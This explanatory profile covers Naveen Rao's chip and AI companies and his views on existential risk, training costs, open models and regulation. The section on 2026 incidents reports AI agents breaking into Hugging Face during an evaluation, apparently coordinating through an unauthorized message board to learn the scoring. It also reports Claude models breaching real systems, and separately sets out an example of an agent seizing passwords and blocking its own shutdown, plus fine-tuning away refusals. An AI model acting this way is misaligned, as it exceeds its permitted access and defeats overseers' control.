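# Naveen Rao on AI risk, open models and the limits of today's AI

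## Who is Naveen Rao, and what has he built?

Naveen Rao is a chip architect and neuroscientist who has founded three companies to make artificial intelligence cheaper to build or run. Intel bought the first, Nervana Systems, in 2016. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing corporate data, bought the second, MosaicML, in 2023. Rao led AI at Databricks until September 2025. He now runs the third, Unconventional AI, which designs low-power computers for neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its parameters.

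Rao also publicly disputes that AI poses much existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In an on-stage interview in November 2023, the interviewer said that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had estimated a 20 percent chance of something going badly wrong. Rao dismissed that estimate as far too high (Newcomer, *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak*, 2023).

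### From chips to neuroscience and back

Rao finished his undergraduate degree in 1997. In mid-2023 he talked about his studies on *Talking AI*, a podcast from Orrick, the law firm that advised him on the sale of his first two companies. A 1995 course on AI left him unsatisfied because he found clever algorithms for narrow problems and nothing he would call intelligent. He got more from a course in computational biology, for which he did a research project on neuromorphic circuits, electronics that imitate nerve cells. He remembered from the project that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he says this fact probably led to everything he did afterwards.

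He spent the next ten years in Silicon Valley startups, designing chips and the software that runs on them. In 2007 he went back to university to study how the brain works, and took a PhD in computational neuroscience at Brown. After short spells as a postdoctoral researcher and in finance, he joined a research group at Qualcomm, the phone-chip maker, to work on neuromorphic processors.

Rao went back to building products because he had decided that companies change technology more than research papers do, and because he could see that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had started to work. He reasoned that if it kept working, computers would need to be redesigned around it. Qualcomm turned down his pitch for that project, but outside investors backed it. Rao tells this story after selling two companies for large sums, so he has probably tidied it. The dates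 do support part of it, since he entered graduate school five years before a neural network won the field's main image-recognition contest in 2012 and made the approach fashionable.

### Nervana and Intel

Nervana started at the beginning of 2014 and designed a processor and its software for training neural networks. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and works backwards through the layers to correct each parameter, a method called backpropagation. The arithmetic is simple but enormous in volume, and much of it can run in parallel, so Nervana planned from the start for many chips to share the work.

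Rao's early pitch to investors featured devices that adapt to their owners, as he recalled in Unusual Ventures' *MosaicML's product-market fit journey* (2023). More broadly, he expected cheaper hardware to lead more people to learn to work with neural networks, just as cheap personal computers had led a generation, including Rao, to learn to program. He also told Unusual Ventures that Nervana was the first AI chip company, while his speaker biography for the RAISE Summit calls it, more narrowly, "the first hardware startup for modern deep learning". He said Nervana pushed Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI processors, to rethink its designs, though that claim rests on his word.

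By 2016 Nervana had raised $24 million. Chips were getting more expensive to develop, and Rao feared an economic downturn after five good years, so he sold to Intel for cash. The podcast Fund Build Scale puts the price at more than $400 million, as do most later accounts, but a TechCrunch headline listed in Founded's *Unconventional AI has raised a staggering $475m at a $4.5b valuation* puts it at $350 million. Rao told Orrick that he would probably have thought differently about selling if he had known how much money was about to flow into AI.

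Intel made Rao a corporate vice president and put him in charge of a new AI division. The division's engineers turned Nervana's work into two lines of chips, one for training networks and one for running them, and Intel presented both to customers in November 2019. A month later, Intel paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli maker of rival chips. In early 2020 it stopped developing Nervana's training chip and backed Habana's instead. Rao left around the same time, after about three and a half years at Intel. He has since said he made mistakes in the Intel deal, including not settling the new division's structure, role and budget before signing.

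### MosaicML and Databricks

Rao thought that other companies, Nvidia above all, were now solving the hardware problem, so his next company, MosaicML, worked on software. He co-founded it in January 2021 to train the same networks on the same chips for much less money. Its researchers first looked for a replacement for backpropagation but gave up on that as impractical. They had more success combining many smaller improvements to the training process, which by Rao's account made training four, five or even ten times as efficient.

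The company's first product was Composer, a free software library released in late 2021. Rao said it let an engineer train a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in 20 minutes on one rented machine instead of three or four hours. The company then moved on to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and underlie systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. It worked with a Stanford research centre to build PubMedGPT, a language model trained on biomedical literature. The company's later business took the same approach, building models for a single field that were cheaper than general ones and, Rao argued, better at their job.

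MosaicML made its money by selling businesses the tools, recipes and computing time to train a model on their own data. The customer kept the finished model. Rao had expected cost to be the main attraction and was surprised by how much companies cared about ownership. A bank, for instance, does not want to hand something central to its business to a supplier. Rao liked to explain the effect of training costs with a simple calculation. If a model costs $10 million to train and earns a 30 percent margin when people use it, it needs roughly $33 million of revenue to recover the training cost. If training costs $1 million, it needs only about $3.3 million, so many more projects become worthwhile.

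The company also gave away its MPT series of open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters, whether or not the data and code behind them are public. Rao told Unusual Ventures that a model goes out of date quickly and that the lasting value lies in the process of building and customising one, which was what MosaicML sold.

Rao and Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, talked at the speakers' dinner of the first Cerebral Valley AI Summit, a conference in San Francisco, in March 2023. On stage at the second summit that November, they described what followed. Ghodsi began looking into MosaicML when he noticed one of his key employees reading its website. The employee told him that MosaicML had just launched a service for running models at prices that would be hard to match. Ghodsi called his head of acquisitions the same day and was told that if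 he wanted MosaicML, he had to call Rao that weekend. Rao said he had seen the proposal coming.

Databricks bought MosaicML for $1.3 billion in a sale that closed in July 2023. According to Ghodsi, MosaicML's annualised revenue had grown from $1 million in January to $20 million by the time of the deal, so Databricks paid about 65 times revenue. Rao had refused offers from several larger companies. He told Orrick that he accepted this one because the corporate customers he wanted to reach already trusted Databricks.

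At Databricks he was first vice president for generative AI and later head of AI. The combined company offered to build models that could interpret a customer's own jargon and records, so that staff could query their data in plain English instead of database code. It also released its own open-weight language model, DBRX, in 2024.

### The dispute over existential risk

While Rao was selling MosaicML, the argument about existential risk from AI, which had mostly occupied specialists, became front-page news. People who worry about this risk usually start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. They argue that such systems could go on to exceed human abilities, that nobody knows how to reliably give them the goals their makers intended, and that people might be unable to correct the wrong goals afterwards.

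In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, and the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The second list of signers made the warning hard to dismiss as an outsider's fear, but it also gave critics reason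 to ask why these people kept building AI.

Rao took up the subject at Cerebral Valley that November without mentioning either document. That leaves open whether he signed or answered them.

### Unconventional AI

Databricks confirmed in September 2025 that Rao was moving to an advisory role and that it planned to invest in his next company, according to Bloomberg's *Databricks AI Chief to Exit, Launch a New Computer Startup* (2025). His co-founders at Unconventional AI are Michael Carbin of MIT and Sara Achour of Stanford, who both study how to program unusual kinds of computer, and MeeLan Lee, who designed analog circuits at Google, Qualcomm and Intel. The company intends to sell computers that use the physical behaviour of circuits directly to run neural networks on a small fraction of the electricity they need today, again with the 20-watt brain as the benchmark.

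On 8 December 2025 the company announced $475 million of seed funding, the first money a startup normally raises, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led the round, and Sequoia, Lux Capital, DCVC and Jeff Bezos joined it. In *Investing in Unconventional*, Andreessen Horowitz called its investment "an incredibly ambitious bet" and noted that analog computers had struggled to scale in the past. UrbanGeekz (2025) reported that Rao presented the $475 million as the first instalment of a plan that could reach $1 billion. Even $1 billion may not be enough, since he guessed in Sourcery's *Brain-Inspired AI Chips* that a first product would take about $1.5 billion.

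By late October 2026, no later round had appeared, and Reuters still gave $475 million as the sum raised. The work had sped up. Rao had allowed three years for research and five to reach a product, but he said in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* (Nellis, 2026) that AI tools had already helped the company make a first test chip and nearly finish a second. The company had released its first family of models, Un-0, in June.

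He lacked people who had shipped finished chips, so he proposed buying NeuReality, an Israeli company that designs chips for running AI models. Its founders' earlier employers include Habana Labs, whose chips had replaced Nervana's at Intel. Neither side disclosed the price. Market estimates in Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality* (2026) range from $150 million to $200 million in cash and shares, below the $220 million at which investors had valued NeuReality in 2023. About 40 NeuReality employees were to join a similar number in California. Both boards had approved the deal by 26 October, and Unconventional AI aimed to complete it before the end of the year.

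### His financial interests, and the record of his views

Rao put $10 million of his own money into Unconventional AI's seed round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos backs $475M seed round for chip startup Unconventional AI* (2025). He took his whole share of the MosaicML sale in Databricks stock and "not a single dime" in cash, he told Orrick. By September 2025 Bloomberg was describing Databricks as a $100 billion company, but how much of his stock Rao still owns is not public. He also backed NeuReality in 2020, when it was worth $12 million, and served on its board, so he was on both sides of the 2026 purchase. AI Council's *Naveen Rao*, a biography from his Databricks years, also lists a board seat at Beacon Biosignals, which analyses recordings of brain activity, and an advisory role at the Allen Institute.

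His opinions are scattered across podcasts, conference appearances, the trade press and short posts on X. Many of the longer conversations were with people who had a stake in his success. Orrick's host had worked on both of his company sales. The Sourcery discussion took place at the offices of Playground Global, an investor in all three of his companies. *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025) is a conversation between Rao and a partner at the firm that co-led his latest funding round. Such hosts ask mostly about companies, money and hardware.

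Existential risk comes up less often, and only briefly. When a journalist asked about it directly at Cerebral Valley, the discussion took about three minutes of a 22-minute session. The published transcript does not mark who is speaking. Newcomer's written summary credits Rao with the argument that cost alone would hold off any existential danger for a long time. In the transcript, however, the speaker introduces this argument as an attempt to argue the other man's side, and the context suggests that the speaker is Ghodsi. Rao then agreed that the danger would become relevant once a model like GPT-4 cost a cent to make.

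## Why does he reject the argument that AI could destroy humanity?

Rao argues that the threat AI could pose to humanity is too far off and too poorly understood to justify restrictions now, and that people should work on present harms instead. He does not rule out such a threat, and he expects machines to match human intelligence eventually and perhaps surpass it. Almost all his known public comments on the subject are from November 2023.

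### A short record

Rao attended the British government's AI safety summit in early November 2023, as he told Unusual Ventures about two weeks later. He took the question about existential risk on stage at Cerebral Valley on 15 November. Two days later, The Sunday Times released a podcast episode, *MosaicML's Naveen Rao* (2023). Its notes list "the fallacy of AI doomerism" at 21 minutes, which is the notes' wording rather than Rao's. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe likely. The episode is poor evidence of his reasons, because the next topic, his childhood in eastern Kentucky, starts 90 seconds later and no transcript seems to exist.

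The venture capital firm Foundation Capital posted another interview with Rao on 23 December. Its summary, *How to Shape the Future of AI* (2023), lists AGI, regulation and the recent turmoil at OpenAI among the topics but does not mention extinction. Rao appeared on *Generative Now*, a podcast from his later investor Lightspeed, in August 2024, according to the podcast directory Podm8. The episode notes describe open source as the key to safety, which fits what he had said the year before.

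No dated statement by Rao on existential risk from 2025 or 2026 was found, and no established outlet appears to have quoted a post of his on X about it. His reasoning therefore has to come from two transcripts: one from Unusual Ventures, which labels its speakers, and one from Cerebral Valley, which does not.

### No autonomous machine existed

Rao's most general argument is that the fear is premature. The feared disaster would need a machine that makes its own decisions and acts on them in the world. In November 2023 nobody had one, and nobody understood the existing systems well enough to say what such a machine would be like. He concluded that it was too early to regulate development, and told Unusual Ventures that he would rather wait for better data.

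At Cerebral Valley, Ghodsi apparently said that Rao saw much less existential risk than Ghodsi did. Rao rejected Amodei's figure of 20 percent but didn't give one of his own.

People who fear catastrophe can accept that no such machine existed. Nate Soares, a longtime researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend), said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if people build superhuman AI soon, with anything like today's methods and understanding, it "would be a death sentence". His claim is about future AI, so the weakness of current systems does not count against it.

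The disagreement is about whether there will be useful warnings. Waiting for data works when people can survive the early failures and those failures are similar enough to later ones to learn from. Air safety improved this way, through lessons from successive crashes. But a machine able to overpower people might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding, and people might not survive the first unmistakable failure. Rao does not answer this objection in either transcript.

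### Training costs too much for a model to reproduce

Ghodsi's version of Rao's view is based on the cost of training. He reasoned that for AI to run out of control, it would have to produce new and better versions of itself. Training a model like GPT-4 takes a lot of money and time, and scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing, imply that a better model will take even more. He concluded that models cannot reproduce and that people are safe for now.

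Ghodsi also described how the protection could fail. If a GPT-4 cost one cent and took one second to make, a program could train many variants, keep the best, vary those and start again. If each round needed 1,000 variants, it would cost $100 billion at $100 million a model, but only $10 at one cent a model.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "reproduce", because a trained model is a set of files that can be copied without training it again. The copy needs suitable hardware to run on, which is a real obstacle but a far smaller one than retraining. A stolen or escaped model could also do harm without producing a better successor.

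Cost is a better argument against rapid self-improvement, but progress does not have to come from brute repetition. An AI that could do research like MosaicML's would help to lower that cost. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect delay. Rao seems to have understood it that way, since he agreed that the danger would become relevant as the cost fell.

### Computer viruses already escape

People worry that a model might copy itself and break out of the system that holds it. In both conversations, Rao argued that computer viruses already do both and that engineers have technical defences against them. He concluded that much of the alarm was about an old software problem labelled "AI", and that the right response was more engineering.

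He has a point about the remedies. Isolating a system, limiting its permissions and repairing known flaws all make escape harder for any program. But an ordinary computer virus follows instructions that its author wrote in advance, so once defenders have a sample, they can recognise it and fix the flaw it uses. A capable AI agent, a model that can use software tools and carry out a task over many steps, can read an error message, look for another flaw and write new code. It is closer to a human intruder, except that its operator can run hundreds of copies at once.

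The comparison also leaves out why an AI would try to escape. Many sceptics argue that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. They say evolution gave animals a desire for status and survival, and nothing has given language models that desire. Rao's training in neuroscience would equip him to make this argument, but no dated statement shows him making it. He is also not on record arguing that people will stay in charge because they control the hardware and the power supply.

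The standard reply to the argument about motives is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, above all gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. For example, a company might give an agent the single goal of keeping a website online. The agent doesn't fear death, but it can't keep the site running if an engineer switches it off, and it can do the job more reliably with extra servers and an administrator's password. So it has a reason to acquire both and to prevent the engineer from switching it off.

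Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the idea to extinction. As the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez summarises his view, superintelligent AI would take over by default because it could pursue its goals better without people, even if it didn't hate them.

Instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for many ends, does not prove that this will happen. A particular model may not pursue any goal persistently, or may be unable to seize what it needs against opposition. Training might also give it a stronger aim that rules out such conduct, such as obeying the engineer. A model that stops after answering one question would also have little use for a server farm.

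### Nobody knows what will happen

According to Newcomer's summary, Rao said that many people who predict AI's course are "full of s**t". The fuller remark in the transcript is less dismissive. The speaker, evidently Rao, calls the models weird and says they could do very damaging things, but adds that nobody knows how. He told Unusual Ventures that the debate was full of guesswork and that ideology drove some of it. He reasoned that rules aimed at problems people have only guessed at will probably miss the real ones, so developers should rely on principles such as openness until real problems appear.

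This is a reasonable warning against confident scenarios but a weaker reason for calm, because ignorance does not make safety the default assumption. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten called this kind of argument "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes safety, the other assumes danger, and each expects the other to prove it wrong.

Rao's claim that nobody knows the probability is also in tension with his claim that 20 percent is far too high. He could instead argue that no data supports the number, which Ghodsi called completely random, but the same objection would apply to a low number.

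Such estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, posted about resigning from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far more. Rao is right to treat these figures as soft, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count and the estimates are personal judgements. But even a 2 percent chance of losing everyone would be an enormous risk, so agreeing on a lower figure would not settle what to do.

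### Who gains from the fear

A more cynical argument, which circulated at Databricks while Rao worked there, is that large AI companies talk up the danger to keep competitors out. Matei Zaharia, the company's chief technology officer, said in ITPro's *OpenAI, others pushing false narratives about LLMs, says Databricks CTO* that stories of doomsday risks and exorbitant costs served to discourage other firms from building generative AI. At Cerebral Valley, a speaker who was probably Ghodsi mocked companies for building a huge model, announcing that it would take over the world and then asking for regulation. Rao complained about people frightening the public, but he doesn't clearly say in either transcript that they did it for profit.

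Commercial motive cannot explain all of the concern. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers of the extinction statement, including Hinton, who had just left Google, and Bengio, a university professor. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Databricks had a commercial interest too, because it sold tools for building the models that a frightened government might restrict.

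### The harms he takes seriously

At Cerebral Valley, Rao named disinformation and the safety of robots as real threats, and mentioned a recent case in which an automated robot had killed a factory worker. One of the two men then brought up AI in weapons, the other agreed, and one of them suggested that this might be something to regulate. The transcript does not show which man said what in this exchange.

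Rao compared generative AI in 2023 to Napster, the music-sharing service that showed how much people wanted music online while ignoring who owned it. He told Unusual Ventures that developers were collecting all the data they could find and that its owners would not put up with this for long. He argued to Orrick that respecting ownership and privacy would help the technology spread, just as Apple's deals with the music industry had helped online music spread. MosaicML and Databricks sold tools for protecting data ownership and privacy, so his concern aligned with his business interests.

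He was less worried about machines replacing people entirely, which he called "a bit science fiction" in the same conversation. He expected AI to assist professionals for the next three to five years. But in the opening clip of This Week in Startups' *How open-source & distributed models can win AI with MosaicML's Naveen Rao* (2023), a speaker, probably Rao, asks how everyone will have a place in a world changed by AI.

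### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

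Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

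Fortune (2026) called the Hugging Face break-in a tangible example of how AI can go rogue, and linked it to record public anxiety. The most direct consequence for Rao's argument is that one of his premises no longer holds. In 2023 he could say that no AI took actions in the world on its own, but agents now do, though only within tasks that people set them.

The virus comparison is also weaker now, because viruses, unlike the AI agents, don't discuss with hundreds of others how to get in. But the Anthropic cases started with a badly configured network, a familiar fault with a familiar fix, which is roughly what Rao would have predicted. The Hugging Face agents' motives resemble those in the website example. They gained unauthorized access because it was useful for something else, and they didn't need a drive to dominate. Neither company's case involved a model training a better successor,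 so they don't affect the argument from cost.

None of this makes extinction likely. The agents were in hacking tests and had narrow aims, and people discovered and investigated what had happened. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to gain far more power and keep it while people tried to take it back, and a break-in at one website is little evidence of how likely that is. The cases also somewhat support Rao's hope that problems will first appear in a form people can learn from, although they include only the failures that somebody noticed.

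Rao told Unusual Ventures in 2023 that appropriate rules could follow once real problems appeared. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company's systems would seem to be such a problem, but he does not appear to have commented on the incidents.

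## What has he said about training costs, open models and regulation?

Rao wants many organisations to build and own AI models instead of renting them from a few large suppliers. That only works if organisations such as hospitals and banks can afford to train them, so MosaicML published training prices for much of its short existence. Most of the figures came from his staff rather than from him.

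### MosaicML's prices

In September 2022 MosaicML asked people on Twitter and LinkedIn what it would cost to train a language model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. About 60 percent guessed more than $1 million. In *Mosaic LLMs*, Venigalla and Li put the cost at about $450,000.

Much of the saving came from training a smaller model on more text, which new research on scaling laws implied would work just as well. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. MosaicML's recipe, with 30 billion parameters and 610 billion tokens, needed 1.1 × 10^23, or 65 percent fewer.

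The $450,000 was a forecast, made before MosaicML had finished training the model. Its MPT-30B, released in June 2023, came close to confirming the claim. It beat GPT-3 on six of the nine measures available for comparison, according to Databricks' *MPT-30B*. But MosaicML had trained it on 1.05 trillion tokens, 1.7 times as many as in the forecast. That much training on Nvidia's A100 chips would cost roughly $900,000 at the company's price of $2.50 per chip-hour and the efficiency it reported.

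The price of training Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, fell faster. In January 2023 MosaicML offered to train an equivalent for under $160,000, while Stability AI, the original developer, had reported a cost of about $600,000. Blalock (2023) stressed that MosaicML's figure was a quote customers could accept. Within months MosaicML had trained an equivalent for $47,700.

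Patel, Yuen and colleagues then estimated in *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)* that a run could cost less than $42,000, excluding evaluation and restarts after hardware failures. MosaicML also didn't train all of Stable Diffusion "from scratch". It trained only the central one of the model's three networks. It took the other two ready-made, ran them over the data once and stored the results, which saved a lot of repeated work.

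The training cost figure for MPT-7B, a language model released in May 2023, is the easiest to check. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* reports that training took about 9.5 days on 440 A100 chips, at $2 per chip-hour. That comes to 100,320 chip-hours (440 × 9.5 × 24) and about $200,600, close to the $200,000 the company advertised.

### What the prices leave out

That sum covers the computer rental for one successful run, but not salaries, collecting and cleaning text, or all the earlier experiments. On the Latent Space podcast episode *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, Abhinav Venigalla, who led the run, said the model had taken six to twelve months to develop. Jonathan Frankle, MosaicML's chief scientist, joked that Venigalla had wanted to kill him for trying to use all the chips on data experiments. Frankle called the finished model a demo, meant to show customers they could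 do the same.

$200,000 was a fair price for those customers, since they were buying a recipe that somebody else had already paid to develop. The figure is a much weaker guide to the cost of developing one.

DBRX, the larger model that Databricks released in March 2024, shows how big the gap can be. Rao told TechCrunch that it took $10 million and two months, according to MSPoweruser's *Databricks' $10 million-worth new DBRX open-source language models are finally here*. Ghodsi later gave a different account in Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI*, saying that Databricks had spent about $20 million on the computing cluster but only $4 million of that on the run that produced DBRX. The rest went on idle machines, smaller trial runs and mistakes.

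Rao's figure was therefore two and a half times the cost of the final run and half the cost of the cluster. A newcomer would pay more than even $20 million. Interconnects' *DBRX* estimated the cost at $10 million to $30 million and advised anyone starting without Databricks' earlier projects to at least double that estimate.

### Cheaper models and bigger budgets

Rao cares about cost because he thinks a technology that is not economically feasible will not spread or change the world, as he told the a16z podcast in 2024. No dated forecast was found in which he said how fast prices would fall, but his company clearly expected them to keep dropping. In May 2023 Frankle had set Venigalla a target of $100,000 for GPT-3 quality, though he was careful not to promise it.

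Databricks' *Introducing DBRX* later compared MPT-7B with a small model that the DBRX team built ten months after it. The two scored almost the same on the company's tests, but the newer one took 3.7 times less computation to train. That is a nearly fivefold gain in efficiency per year, and much of it came from better training data.

These figures all measure the cost of reaching a fixed level of quality. The cost of training the most advanced model can rise even as these figures fall, because developers spend their savings on larger models. Databricks's methods became almost four times as efficient between MPT-7B and the larger DBRX, but the cost of the final training run rose from about $200,000 to $4 million. Lower costs therefore help a bank that wants last year's quality in a model for its own documents, but they don't much help a company that wants to match the leaders.

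### From MPT to DBRX

The table shows that the models became much larger in under a year. Its last column compares each model with 10^26 operations, a threshold lawmakers later used to decide which models to regulate.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | May 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.0 × 10^22 | 0.04% |
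| MPT-30B | June 2023 | 30 billion | 1.05 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 0.2% |
| DBRX | March 2024 | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.6% |

DBRX has 132 billion parameters but uses only 36 billion of them on any one input. Its designers divided parts of the network into 16 "experts", and the model selects four for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, increases a model's capacity without a matching rise in computation per token.

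MPT-7B roughly matched LLaMA-7B, a Meta model of the same size that could not be used commercially. MosaicML released its base models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work, but it barred commercial use of the chat versions. Willison (2023), in *5th May 2023*, thought the company was giving models away mainly to advertise its paid training service. Frankle's remark about a demo suggests much the same.

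At its release, DBRX led the open models that Databricks tested. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, it scored 73.7 percent, ahead of the 70.0 percent reported for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but well behind GPT-4's 86.4 percent. On a standard programming test, it scored 70.1 percent, slightly above the score OpenAI had first published for GPT-4.

As the company's models became more expensive, it released them under stricter licences. *Databricks Releases DBRX, a State-of-the-Art Generative AI LLM* called DBRX's licence semi-open because it forbade using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users also had to ask for permission to use it.

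DBRX appears to have been the last large general-purpose model Databricks released, and Newcomer's headline describes the company as "sidestepping the model wars". Other developers kept releasing such models, and the best open-weight ones in December 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models.

### The case for open weights, and the main objection

Rao's commercial reasons for openness are about control. NVIDIA's *MosaicML Helps AI Users Boost Accuracy, Cut Costs and Save Time* summarises a mid-2023 podcast on which he discussed why companies may want to decide how a model behaves, keep their data private and improve their products quickly. A customer that rents a model depends on its supplier for all three and pays whatever the supplier charges. According to Newcomer, Rao and Ghodsi also disputed that one general-purpose model would eventually do everything. If they are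 right, the market will have many specialised models and need many organisations able to build them.

Rao has also defended open models on safety grounds. When DBRX came out, Sam Altman held that open models have their place but that the most powerful models should stay closed for safety. Rao told Capital Brief that this was "hogwash". "If you're really serious about safety, you need to decentralise it," he said. He did not believe that putting one supposedly more altruistic group in charge would make the world safe.

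One danger is that a company with sole control of a very powerful system could abuse it or make a mistake that nobody outside can see. Open weights are a good answer to this because outsiders can examine the model and build defences with it, and no single company can cut off everyone's access.

The main objection to open models concerns a different danger: once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot take them back, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. A chat model refuses dangerous requests mostly because of how its parameters were trained, and further training can undo that. MosaicML advertised that customers could adapt MPT-30B to their own data in hours for a few hundred dollars, and somebody who wants to remove its refusals can use the same method. With DBRX, even that was unnecessary, because Databricks also released the base version, which had not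 yet been trained to act as an assistant.

*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports Yoshua Bengio's argument that open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm and that banning illegal activity in the terms of service does not remedy it. The argument fits the DBRX licence fairly well. Databricks prohibits harmful uses in the licence and reserves the right to restrict them "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to do that to a copy running on somebody else's computers.

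Rao's remarks to Capital Brief don't address this. Decentralisation helps when the many people with good intentions can stop the few with bad ones, as they often can in software security. It helps much less if one person with a model could cause a disaster before anyone responds. How serious that risk is depends on what the model can do, and DBRX could do little that closed models didn't already offer. Altman was also talking about the most powerful models, and DBRX wasn't one. The disagreement matters more now that open models are only months behind closed ones.

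### Rao on regulation

Rao's best-documented views on regulation date from his years at Intel. He published them under his own name but as an executive, so they are also Intel's positions. In his 2017 post *Intel Recommends Public Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, he called for a public conversation about AI policy and presented five principles, including support for research and open development, wider access to data, and accountability for discrimination by algorithms.

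Rao went further in July 2018, asking governments in *Intel Editorial* to "apply regulation sparingly" and warning that those too eager to forbid AI would hold it back (Rao, 2018). He also asked them to fund research into the safety and security of AI systems, which he thought would clarify what rules the technology would need. So he expected some regulation to follow the research. His view in 2023 that it was too early to regulate development is consistent with this.

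In March 2019 he and David Hoffman, also of Intel, called for a national AI strategy, as ExecutiveBiz's *Naveen Rao, David Hoffman Outline Four Key Pillars* reported. One pillar of Intel's plan was to remove legal and policy barriers to using AI, according to Nextgov's *Here's What One Tech Titan Thinks a National AI Strategy Should Be* (2019).

His best-known later comments are harder to establish without a transcript. His interview on This Week in Startups of 1 June 2023 ended with about six minutes on what the episode description calls "the potential problems with centralized regulation" and the chapter list calls "Thoughts on OpenAI becoming ClosedAI". These labels suggest that Rao and the host, Jason Calacanis, discussed rules that would leave power with a few companies, but they are the programme's words and don't show what Rao himself argued. A later episode also has a short segment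 on regulation and open-source AI.

No statement by Rao was found on the two American measures that did most to make computing power a test of which AI models the law covers. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic misuse, be able to shut down models under their control, and hire outside auditors.

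An *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill argued that it would stifle open-source development. Matei Zaharia of Databricks signed as a Berkeley professor, so his signature is not evidence of the company's position. Rao is not among the 228 signatories. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Federal policy has since moved towards the sparing regulation Rao recommended at Intel, though nothing suggests that he influenced it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order to limit state AI laws. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025) criticised the order. An earlier draft of a 2026 order on frontier models had proposed only voluntary sharing of models with the government, and the final order was even lighter, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

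### Would a compute threshold have hurt companies like his?

Fortune (2024) reported that opponents of SB 1047 argued it would concentrate AI in a few rich companies. This is the regulatory-capture argument, in which large firms welcome rules because they can afford lawyers and auditors that smaller rivals can't.

Supporters answered that the bill would not have applied to small developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, a threshold borrowed from the executive order. Training DBRX took 6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion, or 2.6 × 10^24, operations, about 1/39 of that threshold. Databricks was also well under the cost threshold, at $20 million for the whole cluster. At DBRX's cost per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost around $150 million, so the two thresholds were roughly equivalent. The bill also covered fine-tuning,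 the further training of an existing model, but only above $10 million, while MosaicML's customers were paying hundreds of dollars.

Another problem with the capture argument is that, according to Kohler, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, even though the argument implies they would benefit from it. Anthropic gave it measured support after obtaining some amendments.

A better version of the worry is that Meta or another developer might stop releasing large open models if it could be held liable for what other people did with them. Small companies often build on these models, which someone else has paid for. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that the shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on them. The California State Assembly committee that analysed the bill replied that developers would only need to be able to shut down models they controlled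 themselves, so downloaded copies would not contain a kill switch. This answers Li's concern but doesn't address developers' fear of liability.

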